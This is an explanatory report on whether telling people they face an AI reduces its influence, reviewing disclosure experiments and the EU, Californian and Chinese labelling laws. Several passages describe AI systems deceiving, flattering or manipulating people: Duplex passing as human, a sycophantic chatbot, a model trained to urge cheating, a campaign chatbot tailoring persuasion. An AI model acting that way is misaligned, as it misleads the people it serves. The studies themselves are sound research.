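# Does telling people they are dealing with an AI reduce its influence on them?

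## Why disclosure is expected to protect people

Identity disclosure means telling people that an adviser, conversation partner or author is an AI system. A growing number of laws require it, including Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, partly in the expectation that people who know they are dealing with a machine will be harder to mislead. Experiments can test whether disclosure changes people's behaviour in this way.

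A customer opens a chat window to question a charge on her phone bill. The agent sorts out the charge and then recommends a more expensive contract. Would she be less likely to take it if the company had stated at the top of the window that the agent is an AI?

People often do not know whether they are talking to an AI. *RealityTest* (2026) takes reports of this uncertainty from a survey and from Reddit posts, and sorts them into three scenarios. In "service automation", such as a phone company's chat, the customer and the company want much the same thing and the stakes are low to moderate. In "adversarial deception", the operator profits from the user's mistake. In "consensual immersion", the user knowingly talks to an AI companion or role-plays with it, but may become less aware over time that it is an AI. Disclosure could help most in cases of adversarial deception, but those operators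 also have the least reason to comply with a disclosure requirement.

Much of the literature calls identity disclosure "transparency", a word with two meanings. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), distinguish disclosing how a machine makes decisions from disclosing that it is a machine. A bank might explain why its software refused a loan, or tell callers that the voice on the line is synthetic, and it could do either without the other. The two practices can also have opposite aims. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) treats explanation as a possible remedy for people's reluctance to use a model's predictions, whereas lawmakers who demand identity disclosure usually hope it will make people more cautious.

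### The argument as a chain

The behavioural premise appears in plain words in the work of Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, who tested disclosure with dishonest advice in a die-rolling experiment. By "algorithmic transparency" they mean the mandatory disclosure that an AI is present, and the policy, they write, "rests on the assumption that people adjust their behaviour" on learning that they face an AI and not a human. Spelled out, the argument needs five things to be true:

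1. The person notices the disclosure.
2. She believes it.
3. It tells her something she did not already know.
4. She trusts the message less because of it.
5. She acts differently as a result.

If any one of these is false, her behaviour stays where it was, and each can be false while the others hold.

People miss disclosures more often than one might expect. Jost, Kruschinski and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible transparency*, tracked the eyes of 177 students as they scrolled through a mock Facebook feed containing one political advertisement. The disclaimer concerned sponsorship, not AI, but the problem is the same. About 36% of the students looked at Facebook's older disclaimer, 41% at its newer one, and 43% at a version the researchers had framed in blue to make it conspicuous. Those differences were not statistically significant. However, 49% of the students whose feed had the framed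 version correctly recalled one sponsored post, compared with 18% and 10% for Facebook's own versions.

People also often miss AI labels. Marketing Dive reported on a study of 900 Americans by MediaScience, an advertising research firm that has its own AI video platform. When a text label stayed on screen throughout an advertisement, 49% of viewers realised that AI had generated it. With an icon the figure was 38%, barely above the 36% among viewers who saw no label, although participants said they preferred the icon. Often there is no label. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 AI-made images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such material. LinkedIn and Pinterest had the highest labelling rate, at 67%. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, and AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* reports that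 Instagram's label does not appear on the web version and often takes a second click to see in the app.

People who notice and believe a disclosure may already know they are dealing with an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of participants who saw no label answered afterwards that they had been talking with an AI chatbot, compared with 99% of those who saw one. The label might have worked as a reminder, but it gave almost nobody new information.

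The evidence for the chain is better on trust. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews work by Schilke and Reimann, who found across 13 experiments that disclosing AI use lowered trust in the people and organisations that disclosed it, because their conduct seemed less legitimate. But this is trust in the discloser, and the protective argument depends on people distrusting the message. The same review describes a study by Rae in which readers thought less of the qualifications and effort of writers labelled as AI users, but their trust in the quality of the text did not vary.

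People who distrust an AI may not act on that distrust. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot that flattered them. Telling participants only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. Warnings about the flattery lowered their moral trust in it by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations (about 0.2 usually counts as small), but had limited effect on how susceptible they were to its advice.

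### Aversion, appreciation or indifference

Leib and colleagues set out three rival predictions about how learning that a machine wrote a message affects people's trust in it, each supported by research.

Disclosure is expected to protect people partly because they will follow advice less if they know it comes from a machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion*. Forecasters in their experiments lost confidence in a statistical algorithm more quickly than in a human who had made the same mistake, and avoided the algorithm even after seeing it outperform the human. Leib and colleagues suggest a further reason for ethical choices, where people look to others to learn what is acceptable and may see a human's advice as better evidence of that than a program's.

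The opposite prediction is algorithm appreciation, the name that Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave to their own result. In one of their experiments 202 people guessed a man's or woman's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. Some read that the figure came from an algorithm, others that it came from earlier participants. The researchers then computed the weight each person gave to the advice:

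weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who first estimates 143 pounds, is advised 163 and changes their estimate to 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.45. That was the average weight when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm. When the same advice was labelled as coming from a person, the average was 0.30, so the algorithm label increased its influence by half. When the team asked active researchers to predict the outcome of a similar experiment, they expected people to give the algorithm's advice less weight than a person's.

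Third, the source of the advice may make no difference. People tempted to cheat may want an excuse more than guidance, and a program's advice can serve as an excuse just as well as a person's. Leib and colleagues note that people already assign AI systems part of the blame for bad outcomes.

Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation conflict less than they seem to. Logg and colleagues point out that others routinely cite the 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, although participants in its control conditions chose the algorithm more often than they chose themselves or another person. Dietvorst and colleagues documented a reaction to seeing an algorithm err. An AI label doesn't show people any errors, so their finding supports the case for disclosure less than the term "algorithm aversion" suggests.

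Whether people prefer AI or humans also depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), combines 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI (d = 0.27) when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for a personal touch. Otherwise they favoured humans (d = −0.50). MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives examples of both. People prefer AI for forecasting sales and estimating a painting's age, but resist it for diagnosing skin cancer and recommending films, however capable it is. Preferences for advice follow the same pattern. On a scale from 0 (a preference for AI advice) to 100 (a preference for human advice), participants in *Me vs. the machine?* averaged about 63 across ten topics. They leaned towards AI only for technology and software,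 and most strongly towards humans for dating and relationships.

These figures suggest that an AI label would weaken the influence of personal advice and perhaps strengthen that of technical advice. But most of this research compares an AI with a human adviser, and often lets people choose between them. A disclosure only tells a reader the source of a message she already has. The argument is the same with or without the label, and the unlabeled version often names no author at all. A strong preference for human doctors may therefore not lead someone to discount a persuasive paragraph when she learns, after reading it, that an AI wrote it.

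### Google Duplex and the right to know

The demand for disclosure became prominent in May 2018, when Google presented a system that telephones businesses to make bookings for its user. Leviathan and Matias (2018), in *Google Duplex*, explained that the system said "hmm" and "uh", which made conversations sound more natural in user studies. They called transparency a key part of a good experience and promised to make the intent of the call clear, but they did not promise that the caller would identify itself as a machine.

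At Google's developer conference, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of calls to a hair salon and a restaurant whose staff apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. The audience cheered, but others were appalled. In *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*, Meyer (2018) recounts that the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying" and that Google replied within days that it was designing the feature "with disclosure built-in". Among the reactions collected by the NZ Herald, Miles Brundage, then a research fellow at Oxford, wanted people to be given some notification that they were interacting with an AI. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thought a bot should at the very least answer truthfully when someone asks whether it is one. He added that a recognisable machine voice would probably make bots more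 efficient, which seems to conflict with what Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues reported the following year. The law professor Tim Wu had already called in 2017 for "Blade Runner" laws against machines that hide their identity.

These critics objected to Duplex's pretence of being human when it booked a haircut. None of them complained that it had talked the salon into a bad deal. Their objection is part of a case for disclosure that does not depend on any prediction about how people will behave.

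Part of the case for disclosure is that it protects people's autonomy. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that only the people who interact with a machine may decide whether it can hide that it is a machine, because letting anyone else decide would violate their autonomy and dignity. People cannot decide this separately for each interaction, because a machine that asks permission to pass as human reveals that it is not. They would have to agree on a general policy in advance. The researchers allow that people might choose concealment if it brought enough practical benefit, as orchestras chose to audition musicians behind a screen.

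Jost and colleagues cite another reason for disclosure, Moran's argument that viewers have a right to know when someone is exposing them to biased persuasion. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) makes the related claim that an AI system should give an explicit answer whenever a user asks whether it is human, because broad social trust depends on people being able to find out.

Of the aims of disclosure, accountability is the one least served by telling people they are dealing with an AI. A person with a complaint needs to know whom to complain to, and "this is an AI" doesn't tell them. *Personhood credentials* (2024) describes a form of fraud in which an AI agent truthfully says it is an AI but pretends to act for a user who does not exist. The NZ Herald noted at the time of Duplex that American robocall rules require disclosure of the person or business that initiated the call.

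The case for disclosure based on autonomy and the right to know would still hold if an experiment found no statistically significant difference (a null result) between people who saw a disclosure and people who did not. If the salon's receptionist had a right to know that the caller was an AI, she had it whether or not knowing would have changed her decision to take the booking. *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes an experiment in which labels changed who people thought had written a policy message but did not significantly change how far the message persuaded them. By similar reasoning, the brief concludes that labels may still enhance transparency but need to be combined with other safeguards.

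Evidence can still count against the rights-based case, but at different points in the chain. A label that people don't see or believe doesn't inform them, so an icon that viewers overlook neither satisfies their right to know nor protects them.

### What would count as protection

An AI system's influence is the change that its message or conduct causes in someone's beliefs, intentions or actions. Some of that change is for the better. In the weight-guessing experiment, the advice was 163 pounds and the true weight was 164, so anyone who discounted the advice was likely to guess less accurately. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, professional forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

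Labels can produce the same kind of loss. *LLM or Human?* cites a study by Parshakov and colleagues in which people preferred AI-written answers when they did not know the source, but less so when they did. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes an older finding that readers rated news articles more favourably when told a human had written them, even where the computer-written versions had scored higher on credibility in a blind comparison.

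A label that makes people less willing to follow AI advice can reduce the influence of sound advice as well as harmful advice. In a hypothetical case, people receive 100 pieces of AI advice, 90 sound and 10 harmful, and follow half of each kind. If a label makes them a fifth less likely to follow any of it, they follow one fewer harmful piece and nine fewer sound ones. That may be a good trade if the harmful advice concerns someone's life savings and the sound advice concerns restaurants, but it is a bad one if all the advice matters about equally. An experiment that offers people only bad advice cannot show whether a label reduces harmful influence in particular or all influence.

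Ideally, disclosure would lead people to reject more bad advice and as little good advice as possible. It is hard to see how a bare AI label could do this unless it prompts people to check the advice. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a source label as supplying a category but no evidence about the thing itself.

The same paper reviews research on credibility warnings, which established a side effect called the "implied truth effect". When only some items in a feed carry a warning, readers find the unmarked ones more credible, even after researchers explain how the labelling works. If the effect extends to AI labels, a platform that marks 15 synthetic images in 105 may make the other 90 seem more credible.

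### How to read the experiments

Almost all the useful evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign participants to see the same message with or without a label. The label is the only systematic difference between the groups, so if their later behavior differs by more than chance would produce, the difference was caused by the label. A further group that sees no message is valuable because it lets researchers measure how much influence the unlabeled message had, and therefore how much the label could have reduced.

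Measuring the effect of disclosure requires comparing labelled and unlabelled versions of a text. This is easily confused with comparing unlabelled AI-written and human-written text, which measures how well the AI writes. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) urges other researchers to keep the two comparisons separate.

People can also be mistaken about the source. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues paired participants with either a human or a bot, and told about half of each group the truth about their partner and the rest a falsehood. Comparing the four resulting groups let the researchers separate the effect of the bot's conduct from the effect of believing one's partner to be a bot. In experiments without such deception, the result depends on what the unlabelled group assumed. If nearly all of them had already guessed that they faced an AI,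 as in the chatbot experiment above, the labelled and unlabelled groups hardly differ in what they believe. Asking participants afterwards whether they saw a label is only a partial check, because in that same experiment 29.5% of the unlabelled group reported a label that the researchers had never shown them.

Attitudes are easier to measure than actions, but the two do not always change together, so a measure of one cannot replace a measure of the other. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports in its full title that labelling "has limited broader effects". By contrast, in a meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, people rated human and AI advice about equally when they only had to evaluate it, but preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it.

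Null results need the most careful interpretation because they make up much of the disclosure literature. A null result alone does not show that an effect is zero. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* correctly specifies in advance, in its design table, that a non-significant result "implies no evidence for change".

In the experiment by Leib and colleagues, AI advice to cheat raised the average die roll that people reported by 0.609 when they did not know the source. Disclosing the source changed that average by 0.020, with a confidence interval from −0.244 to 0.286. A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes compatible with the data, usually at the 95% level. The best estimate of disclosure's effect is close to zero, but the data are also compatible with disclosure reducing the advice's effect by two-fifths or increasing it by nearly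 half.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) reports that an AI label did not change how reviewers of computer code rated the coder's competence. An earlier study by Gai and colleagues had found a penalty of d = −0.31. The new experiment had a better than 99% chance of detecting a penalty that large, but it could have missed a much smaller one. It is also uncertain how many reviewers noticed the label. The researchers had not asked them and could only count comments that mentioned AI, which were 28 of 238 on labelled code and 7 of 236 on unlabelled code.

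Researchers need an equivalence test to claim that a disclosure made practically no difference. They decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, say d = 0.1, and then check whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. A small experiment will usually fail this test even when the true effect is zero, because its confidence interval is too wide to fit within those limits.

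## What the disclosure laws require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. It places some duties on "providers", who develop an AI system and market it or put it to use under their own name, and others on "deployers", who use a system in their professional work. The table follows the official wording in the European Commission's *Article 50*. Every duty also has an exception for certain systems that the law permits for fighting crime.

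| Duty | Who owes it | Other exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI | Provider | AI use is obvious |
| Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them | Provider | Standard editing; no substantial change to the user's material |
| Tell people that a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data | Deployer | None |
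| Label deepfakes | Deployer | Lighter duty for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works |
| Label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | A human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility |

Only the second duty starts later for some systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers whose systems were on the market before August four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks. It also postponed the rules for AI in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit by sixteen months, but did not change the start date for chatbot notices.

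A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is whichever is lower. These figures appear in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but regulators will probably use them as a starting point.

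A private individual who makes a deepfake for fun and posts it on social media does not have to label it, because deployers' duties cover only professional use. The platform does not have to label it either, because hosting someone else's content does not make a company a deployer. The European Commission encourages platforms to keep marks and labels that others have added, and the largest platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act to limit the risks of such content. The company whose software made the deepfake must still mark it, but the mark only has to be readable by software.

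### Telling someone that she is talking to an AI

The European Commission names helpdesk chatbots among the systems that now need a notice telling people in the EU that they are dealing with an AI. A banner reading "You are interacting with an AI system" would be enough, as would an opening message from the chatbot or, on the telephone, a spoken statement at the start of the call. A clause in the terms and conditions would not be enough on its own. Neither would an invisible watermark, a vague reference to an "assistant", or a general statement that services on the website use AI. The Commission also rejects "this system uses LLMs" (large language models) because it doesn't make clear that the customer is not talking to a person.

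One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. The Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as financial or health advice, long conversations with people in distress, and AI companions. It also warns of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear everywhere. Whenever someone asks whether they are dealing with an AI, the system must tell them, as *Disclosure By Design* proposed.

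The duty to disclose ends when a human takes over the conversation. If an employee properly reviews an AI draft and sends it herself, the customer is dealing with the employee and doesn't need to be notified. A company can't avoid the duty merely by making it possible for an employee to step in.

The guidelines require more than Article 50 does of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as bookings and purchases. If Google Duplex phoned a salon in Paris today, it would have to tell the receptionist that it was an AI and whom it was calling for. The European Commission says the second requirement is needed for accountability. It suggests that agents could prove their identity and authority with electronic credentials, which might help prevent fraud where an honest-sounding agent acts for a user who does not exist.

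Article 50 makes an exception where the AI would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a standard taken from consumer law. The Commission reads this exception narrowly. A broad reading could leave the rule with no practical effect, since many people now assume that a chat window is automated. According to the Commission, there must be "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience, and people who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies for the exception, as does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. A chatbot open to the public generally doesn't, because its users may include children, elderly people and others who are easier to mislead.

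On this reading, many notices will go to people who don't need them. Nearly all the participants in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, for example, recognised the AI without a label. A study of users' average behaviour might then find no effect, even if the notice mattered a great deal to the few people it informed.

Article 50 does not require researchers to disclose that a conversational system is an AI if they develop it solely to test whether people can tell it from a human. The exemption ends once someone uses the system for another purpose.

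### Marks for software and labels for people

Machine-readable marks inform people only if a person or a platform checks for them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code written by independent experts, calls for providers in most cases to add both a digitally signed record to the file and an invisible watermark to the content itself. Plain text can't carry an attached record, so it needs only the watermark. Text of fewer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), which includes many social media posts, needs neither.

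Labels on deepfakes must be visible or audible without any special tool. The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented person can count, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. An advertisement that uses AI to make a product look better than it is does count, but one that places an accurate picture of a car against an AI-made background usually doesn't. Content can qualify even if it would fool only part of its foreseeable audience, such as children.

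The exception for text covers much of what professional publishers produce. A newspaper can publish an AI-written article on a council decision without a label if an editor has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. The review has to include fact-checking, not just grammar corrections. A reader who assumes that every unlabelled article was written by a human will therefore often be wrong. She should be able to infer that a human either wrote the article or checked it, which may be more useful to her than knowing how it was written.

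The Code also covers the design of labels for deepfakes and published text. Its signatories must use the capital letters "AI" as the main visual element, place the label where people will recognise it at once, and make it visible without a click. Instagram's label, which often took a second click to see in the app, would not meet the last requirement. The Commission's designers tested several icons with users in a number of member states. All were easy to notice, but those with a word beside the letters did significantly better on noticeability and clarity, so the official icons read "AI + GENERATED" and "AI + MODIFIED". This fits the MediaScience result on text labels and icons.

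About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the part on machine-readable marks. The Commission names Lufthansa, Bulgari and Getty Images among those that signed the part on visible labels. Signing simplifies supervision, and regulators may take it into account when they set a fine, but it does not create a legal presumption that a company complies. The Code does not cover chatbot notices.

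### California, China and the US Congress

California's bot law, Senate Bill 1001, has applied since July 2019 and is much narrower. As enacted, it forbids using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity. The law applies only if the user also intends to deceive the person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. A company that neglects to mention that its sales agent is a bot has therefore not obviously broken the law.

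Anyone who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable under this law. The defence makes sense if people who know they are dealing with a bot can protect themselves. But if disclosure does not reduce the bot's influence, a seller can disclose and lose nothing, while the disclosure does little to protect the buyer. Ordinary laws against fraud and false advertising still apply. California has since added separate rules for companion chatbots.

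China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, issued by four agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, took effect on 1 September 2025. They require "explicit" labels that people can see or hear and "implicit" labels in a file's metadata. For a chatbot, the explicit label can appear in the text or in the interface around it. The requirements depend on the type of content and the service, and apply whether or not anyone intended to deceive.

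China differs most from the EU in what it requires of platforms. Chinese platforms must check uploaded files for implicit labels and warn the public about AI-made content. They must also warn about content that is possibly or apparently AI-made, for instance when the uploader declares it or the platform finds traces of AI generation. A provider may give a user content without an explicit label only if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

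In the US Congress, Representative Ritchie Torres introduced the AI Disclosure Act in June 2023. It would have required generative AI to attach a fixed one-sentence disclaimer to everything it produced, stating that the output came from artificial intelligence. The AI Labeling Act, which Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy introduced the following month, would have required labels on AI-made content and a clear notice from chatbots. The Federal Trade Commission would have enforced both bills. Neither passed before that Congress ended in January 2025.

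### What lawmakers expect disclosure to do

Some of the stated purposes of these laws are predictions about people's behaviour that experiments can test. The European Commission wants chatbot notices to help people avoid relying too much on AI systems and "calibrate their trust", which means trusting a system about as much as it deserves. Both aims require people to respond to the notice, as does the wider aim of reducing manipulation and fraud, at least where the victim is the person who reads the notice.

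The Commission also wants to uphold personal autonomy and human dignity, and to enable people to recognise AI when they encounter it. These aims don't depend on any such prediction.

Two of the stated purposes, informed decisions and preventing deception, could belong to either group. A decision can be "informed" without being different, so a customer who learns that the agent is an AI and still takes the expensive contract may have made an informed decision. "Deception" can mean deception about who is speaking, which a successful notice ends by definition, or about the contract, which the notice may not affect. The European Commission's press release *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) moves from the first meaning to the second in a single sentence, which states that the rules help people recognise AI content and so reduce the risk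 of deception and manipulation.

Calibrated trust is also difficult to achieve because a bare notice gives users no information about how reliable the chatbot is. The Code acknowledges this limit for labels on deepfakes and published text, which it describes as informing people about the content's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness.

None of these laws cites evidence that disclosure changes behaviour. The footnotes to the Commission's guidelines refer to legislation, court judgments and other official documents, and California's statute, China's measures and Torres's bill cite no studies either. The Code comes closest, because its March draft (European Commission, 2026) mentions a review of academic and industry research on AI labelling, but the drafters used that research to decide how labels should look and where they should go. Later tests of the icons measured whether people noticed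 and understood them, and how they affected trust and the perception of authenticity. The Code reports no test of whether the icons changed what people believed, shared or bought.

### A campaign's chatbot

Suppose a political campaign in an EU country puts a chatbot on its candidate's website to win over undecided voters. When a voter asks about housing, the chatbot asks about her rent, age and worries, and then picks the arguments most likely to persuade her.

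Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, a chatbot on a political campaign's website must tell users that it is an AI by the start of the conversation. This duty falls on the provider, which is the software company that supplied the chatbot, or the campaign if it built the system itself. The campaign cannot rely on the exception for obvious AI use, because anyone can visit the website. Calling the chatbot "your campaign assistant" would not meet the requirement. The Commission's examples of settings that call for repeated reminders do not include elections, so one notice might be enough even for a long conversation.

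The voter's private conversation does not count as published text, so the chatbot's answers need no separate public-interest label. If the campaign posted an AI-written housing policy on its website, the policy would need a label unless a human had reviewed it and someone took editorial responsibility for it. The campaign would have to label a synthetic video of the candidate as a deepfake. If the chatbot inferred the voter's mood from her voice, the campaign would have to tell her that too.

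Article 50 does not require the chatbot to tell the voter that its purpose is to change her vote, that it chose its arguments to suit her answers, or that it left out those that favour the other candidate. She can guess some of this from the candidate's name at the top of the page, but that would be harder if the campaign ran the chatbot on a neutral-looking website about housing. If the system counts as an agent acting for the campaign, the European Commission expects it to name the campaign, but it need not explain what the campaign set it up to do. Other rules may fill part of this gap, including the EU's separate regulation on political advertising and the AI Act's ban on certain harmful manipulative techniques.

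An attempt to influence a vote is one of the conditions for liability under California's bot law, but the campaign would not have to tell the voter that this was its aim. Once the chatbot had clearly disclosed that it was a bot, it could keep trying to change her vote without breaking that law.

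## Dishonest advice in a die-rolling experiment

Leib and colleagues paid people more for reporting a higher die roll. They showed most participants advice on whether to lie, and told about half of those who saw it whether a person or an AI had written it. If the assumption behind the disclosure laws is right, people should cheat less when they know the advice to cheat came from an AI.

The researchers first hired 367 people online to write advice for strangers who would later roll a die in private and report the number. Some of these advisers could earn a £3 bonus if a reader reported honestly, and others could earn it if a reader reported a six. They had to write at least 50 words and could not mention particular numbers or reveal what they stood to gain.

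The researchers then trained GPT-J, an open-source language model with six billion parameters, separately on the honest and the dishonest advice, and used it to generate new texts of each kind. One of these texts included the claim that "it pays off to be dishonest". Two coders who knew nothing about the experimental groups checked samples of the human and AI texts for coherence, clear advice and the intended message. They passed 79% of the AI texts, 57% of the honest human texts and 65% of the dishonest human texts. The final set contained 20 texts of each kind.

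In the main part of the experiment, 1,817 other people rolled a die and reported the result. Each point they reported was worth £0.50, up to £3 for a six, but only a randomly chosen tenth of them were paid. One group read no advice. The other eight groups covered every combination of honest or dishonest advice, human or AI author, and disclosed or undisclosed source. Each group had roughly 200 people.

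The disclosure gave much more detail than a label would. People in the disclosed groups read that an AI algorithm had generated the advice, that it was comparable to predictive text on a smartphone, and that it had learned partly from other participants' advice. People in the undisclosed groups read descriptions of both possible sources and were told that there was a 50% chance of each.

### Measuring lies that nobody saw

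Only the participant saw the die, so the researchers could tell whether people in a group had lied, but not which ones. The six faces of a fair die average 3.5, and the average reported by 200 honest people would rarely differ from that by more than about a quarter of a point. An average well above 3.5 therefore shows that some people in the group lied.

People who read no advice reported an average roll of 3.98, about a fifth of the way from the 3.5 expected with honest reporting to the maximum of 6. People who read dishonest AI advice without knowing its source reported an average of 4.59, more than two-fifths of the way.

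Many of them lied by less than they could have. If every liar had reported a six, about 53% of the group would have reported sixes to produce the average of 4.59. Only 32% did, compared with the 17% expected from honest reports, so many people must have reported a four or a five after a low roll.

The table gives the average report in all nine groups. Three of the figures for disclosed sources (honest AI advice, honest human advice and dishonest human advice) follow from the regression coefficients that Leib and colleagues report. Some of the averages are 0.01 higher in the journal version of their article because of rounding.

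| Advice | Source not disclosed | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | – |
| Honest, by AI | 4.00 | 4.07 |
| Honest, by a human | 3.92 | 3.88 |
| Dishonest, by AI | 4.59 | 4.61 |
| Dishonest, by a human | 4.58 | 4.59 |

Dishonest advice increased lying by about the same amount whether an AI or a person wrote it, and whether or not readers knew which. Honest advice had no detectable effect on lying.

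Readers also could not tell the two kinds of text apart. After the die roll, people in the undisclosed groups reread their advice and guessed whether a person or an AI had written it, with a chance of winning £1 for a correct answer. Of 803 people, 401 guessed correctly, about what chance would produce. About 57% guessed AI, both among those who had read AI advice and among those who had read human advice.

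The same team had found this pattern before with an older model, GPT-2, and 1,572 participants (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021, *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice*). That experiment used a two-player version of the task. The first player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second player saw that report, then rolled and reported too. Each player earned $0.50 per point, but only if the two reports matched. Only the first player received advice. First players reported 4.22 on average without advice, 4.22 after honest AI advice and 4.99 after dishonest AI advice whose source was not disclosed. Disclosing that the advice came from an AI again made no significant difference. First players had an extra excuse for lying in this version, since a high report could also earn their partner more.

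In *Replication Report*, Deer, Krishna and Zhang recalculated the main results of the 1,817-person experiment from the original data. They confirmed the direction, size and statistical significance of the estimates, including under other reasonable methods of analysis. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but they added no new participants, so the estimate of disclosure's effect is no more precise.

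### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

The confidence interval for the effect of disclosure runs from −0.244 to 0.286 points, so the experiment cannot rule out that disclosure removed 40% of the dishonest advice's influence. A regulator might reasonably think a one-line notice worthwhile if it prevented that much of the harm from corrupt advice.

An equivalence test at the usual 5% level uses a narrower, 90% interval, which here runs from about −0.20 to 0.24 points on the die (−0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations). The result would therefore pass if the researchers had set the smallest effect that mattered at d = 0.2, but not at d = 0.1. By a standard calculation, an experiment would need about 1,400 people in each group, seven times as many as this one had, for a good chance of showing that disclosure removes less than a quarter of the advice's effect.

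Leib and colleagues also compared statistical models of the reports. The data were at least ten times more likely under a model that included only whether the advice was honest or dishonest than under any model that added the source, its disclosure or both. This is evidence that neither the source nor its disclosure had an effect. But the comparison covers all eight groups that read advice, and four of them read honest advice, which had no influence for disclosure to reduce. It is therefore less informative about disclosing that dishonest advice came from an AI.

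Four extra groups, totaling 793 people, provide another test. Their human advisers earned exactly as much as their readers did, and the researchers trained GPT-J on what these advisers wrote. The resulting advice was more mixed, with 11 of the 20 AI texts urging dishonesty. People who read an AI text reported an average roll of 4.25 when they didn't know the source and 4.56 when they did. A rough calculation suggests that chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 25, and the study made enough comparisons that one such gap is unsurprising. Still, people lied more after disclosure, so it is less likely that the main experiment missed a large protective effect.

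### What the undisclosed groups believed

Leib and colleagues told the undisclosed groups that the author was equally likely to be a person or an AI. They wanted to control what participants believed, and they thought that people who were told nothing would assume a human author. Disclosure therefore took readers only from thinking that the author might be an AI to knowing that it was. Someone who receives a call from a human-sounding AI, by contrast, may feel sure that she is talking to a person.

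The effect of disclosure may be proportional to how much it changes the reader's belief. Going from certainty that the author is human to certainty that it is an AI is twice as large a change as the one in the experiment, so the effect and its interval would also double. The lower end of the interval would then be about −0.49, a reduction of 80% in the advice's influence. If so, the experiment barely limits how much disclosure could protect someone who had been sure that she was dealing with a human.

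A better estimate comes from comparing the groups that knew their dishonest advice came from an AI, which averaged 4.61, with those that knew a human had written theirs, which averaged 4.59. The margin of error for this comparison is roughly 0.3 either way. The AI and human texts were different, but they had almost exactly the same effect when readers did not know the source. Knowing that the author was an AI rather than a human could therefore have removed about two-fifths of the advice's influence, but probably not four-fifths.

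Neither comparison includes people who first thought the adviser was human and then learned it was an AI. Such people might reject the advice because they feel deceived.

### A weak model and a willing reader

GPT-J was a weak model by today's standards. One of its honest texts told readers to make sure that "both dices are resulting in the same number", although the task involved a single die. Current models write much better and can answer a reader's doubts in conversation, which probably makes their advice more influential. It is less clear how this changes the effect of disclosure. Participants learned that their adviser resembled predictive text on a phone, which suggests little authority. Someone who learns today that an AI wrote her advice may assume the AI knows more than she does and trust the advice more.

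It matters more that following the dishonest advice benefited participants, who could earn extra money at the researchers' expense. Unlike the phone customer who pays for an unnecessarily expensive contract, they had no financial reason to be wary of the advice. Their indifference to its source is therefore weak evidence about whether disclosure protects people from advice that harms them, but better evidence about advice that harms someone else. Leib and colleagues give the example of an AI that encourages someone to cheat on a tax return when asked for help with it.

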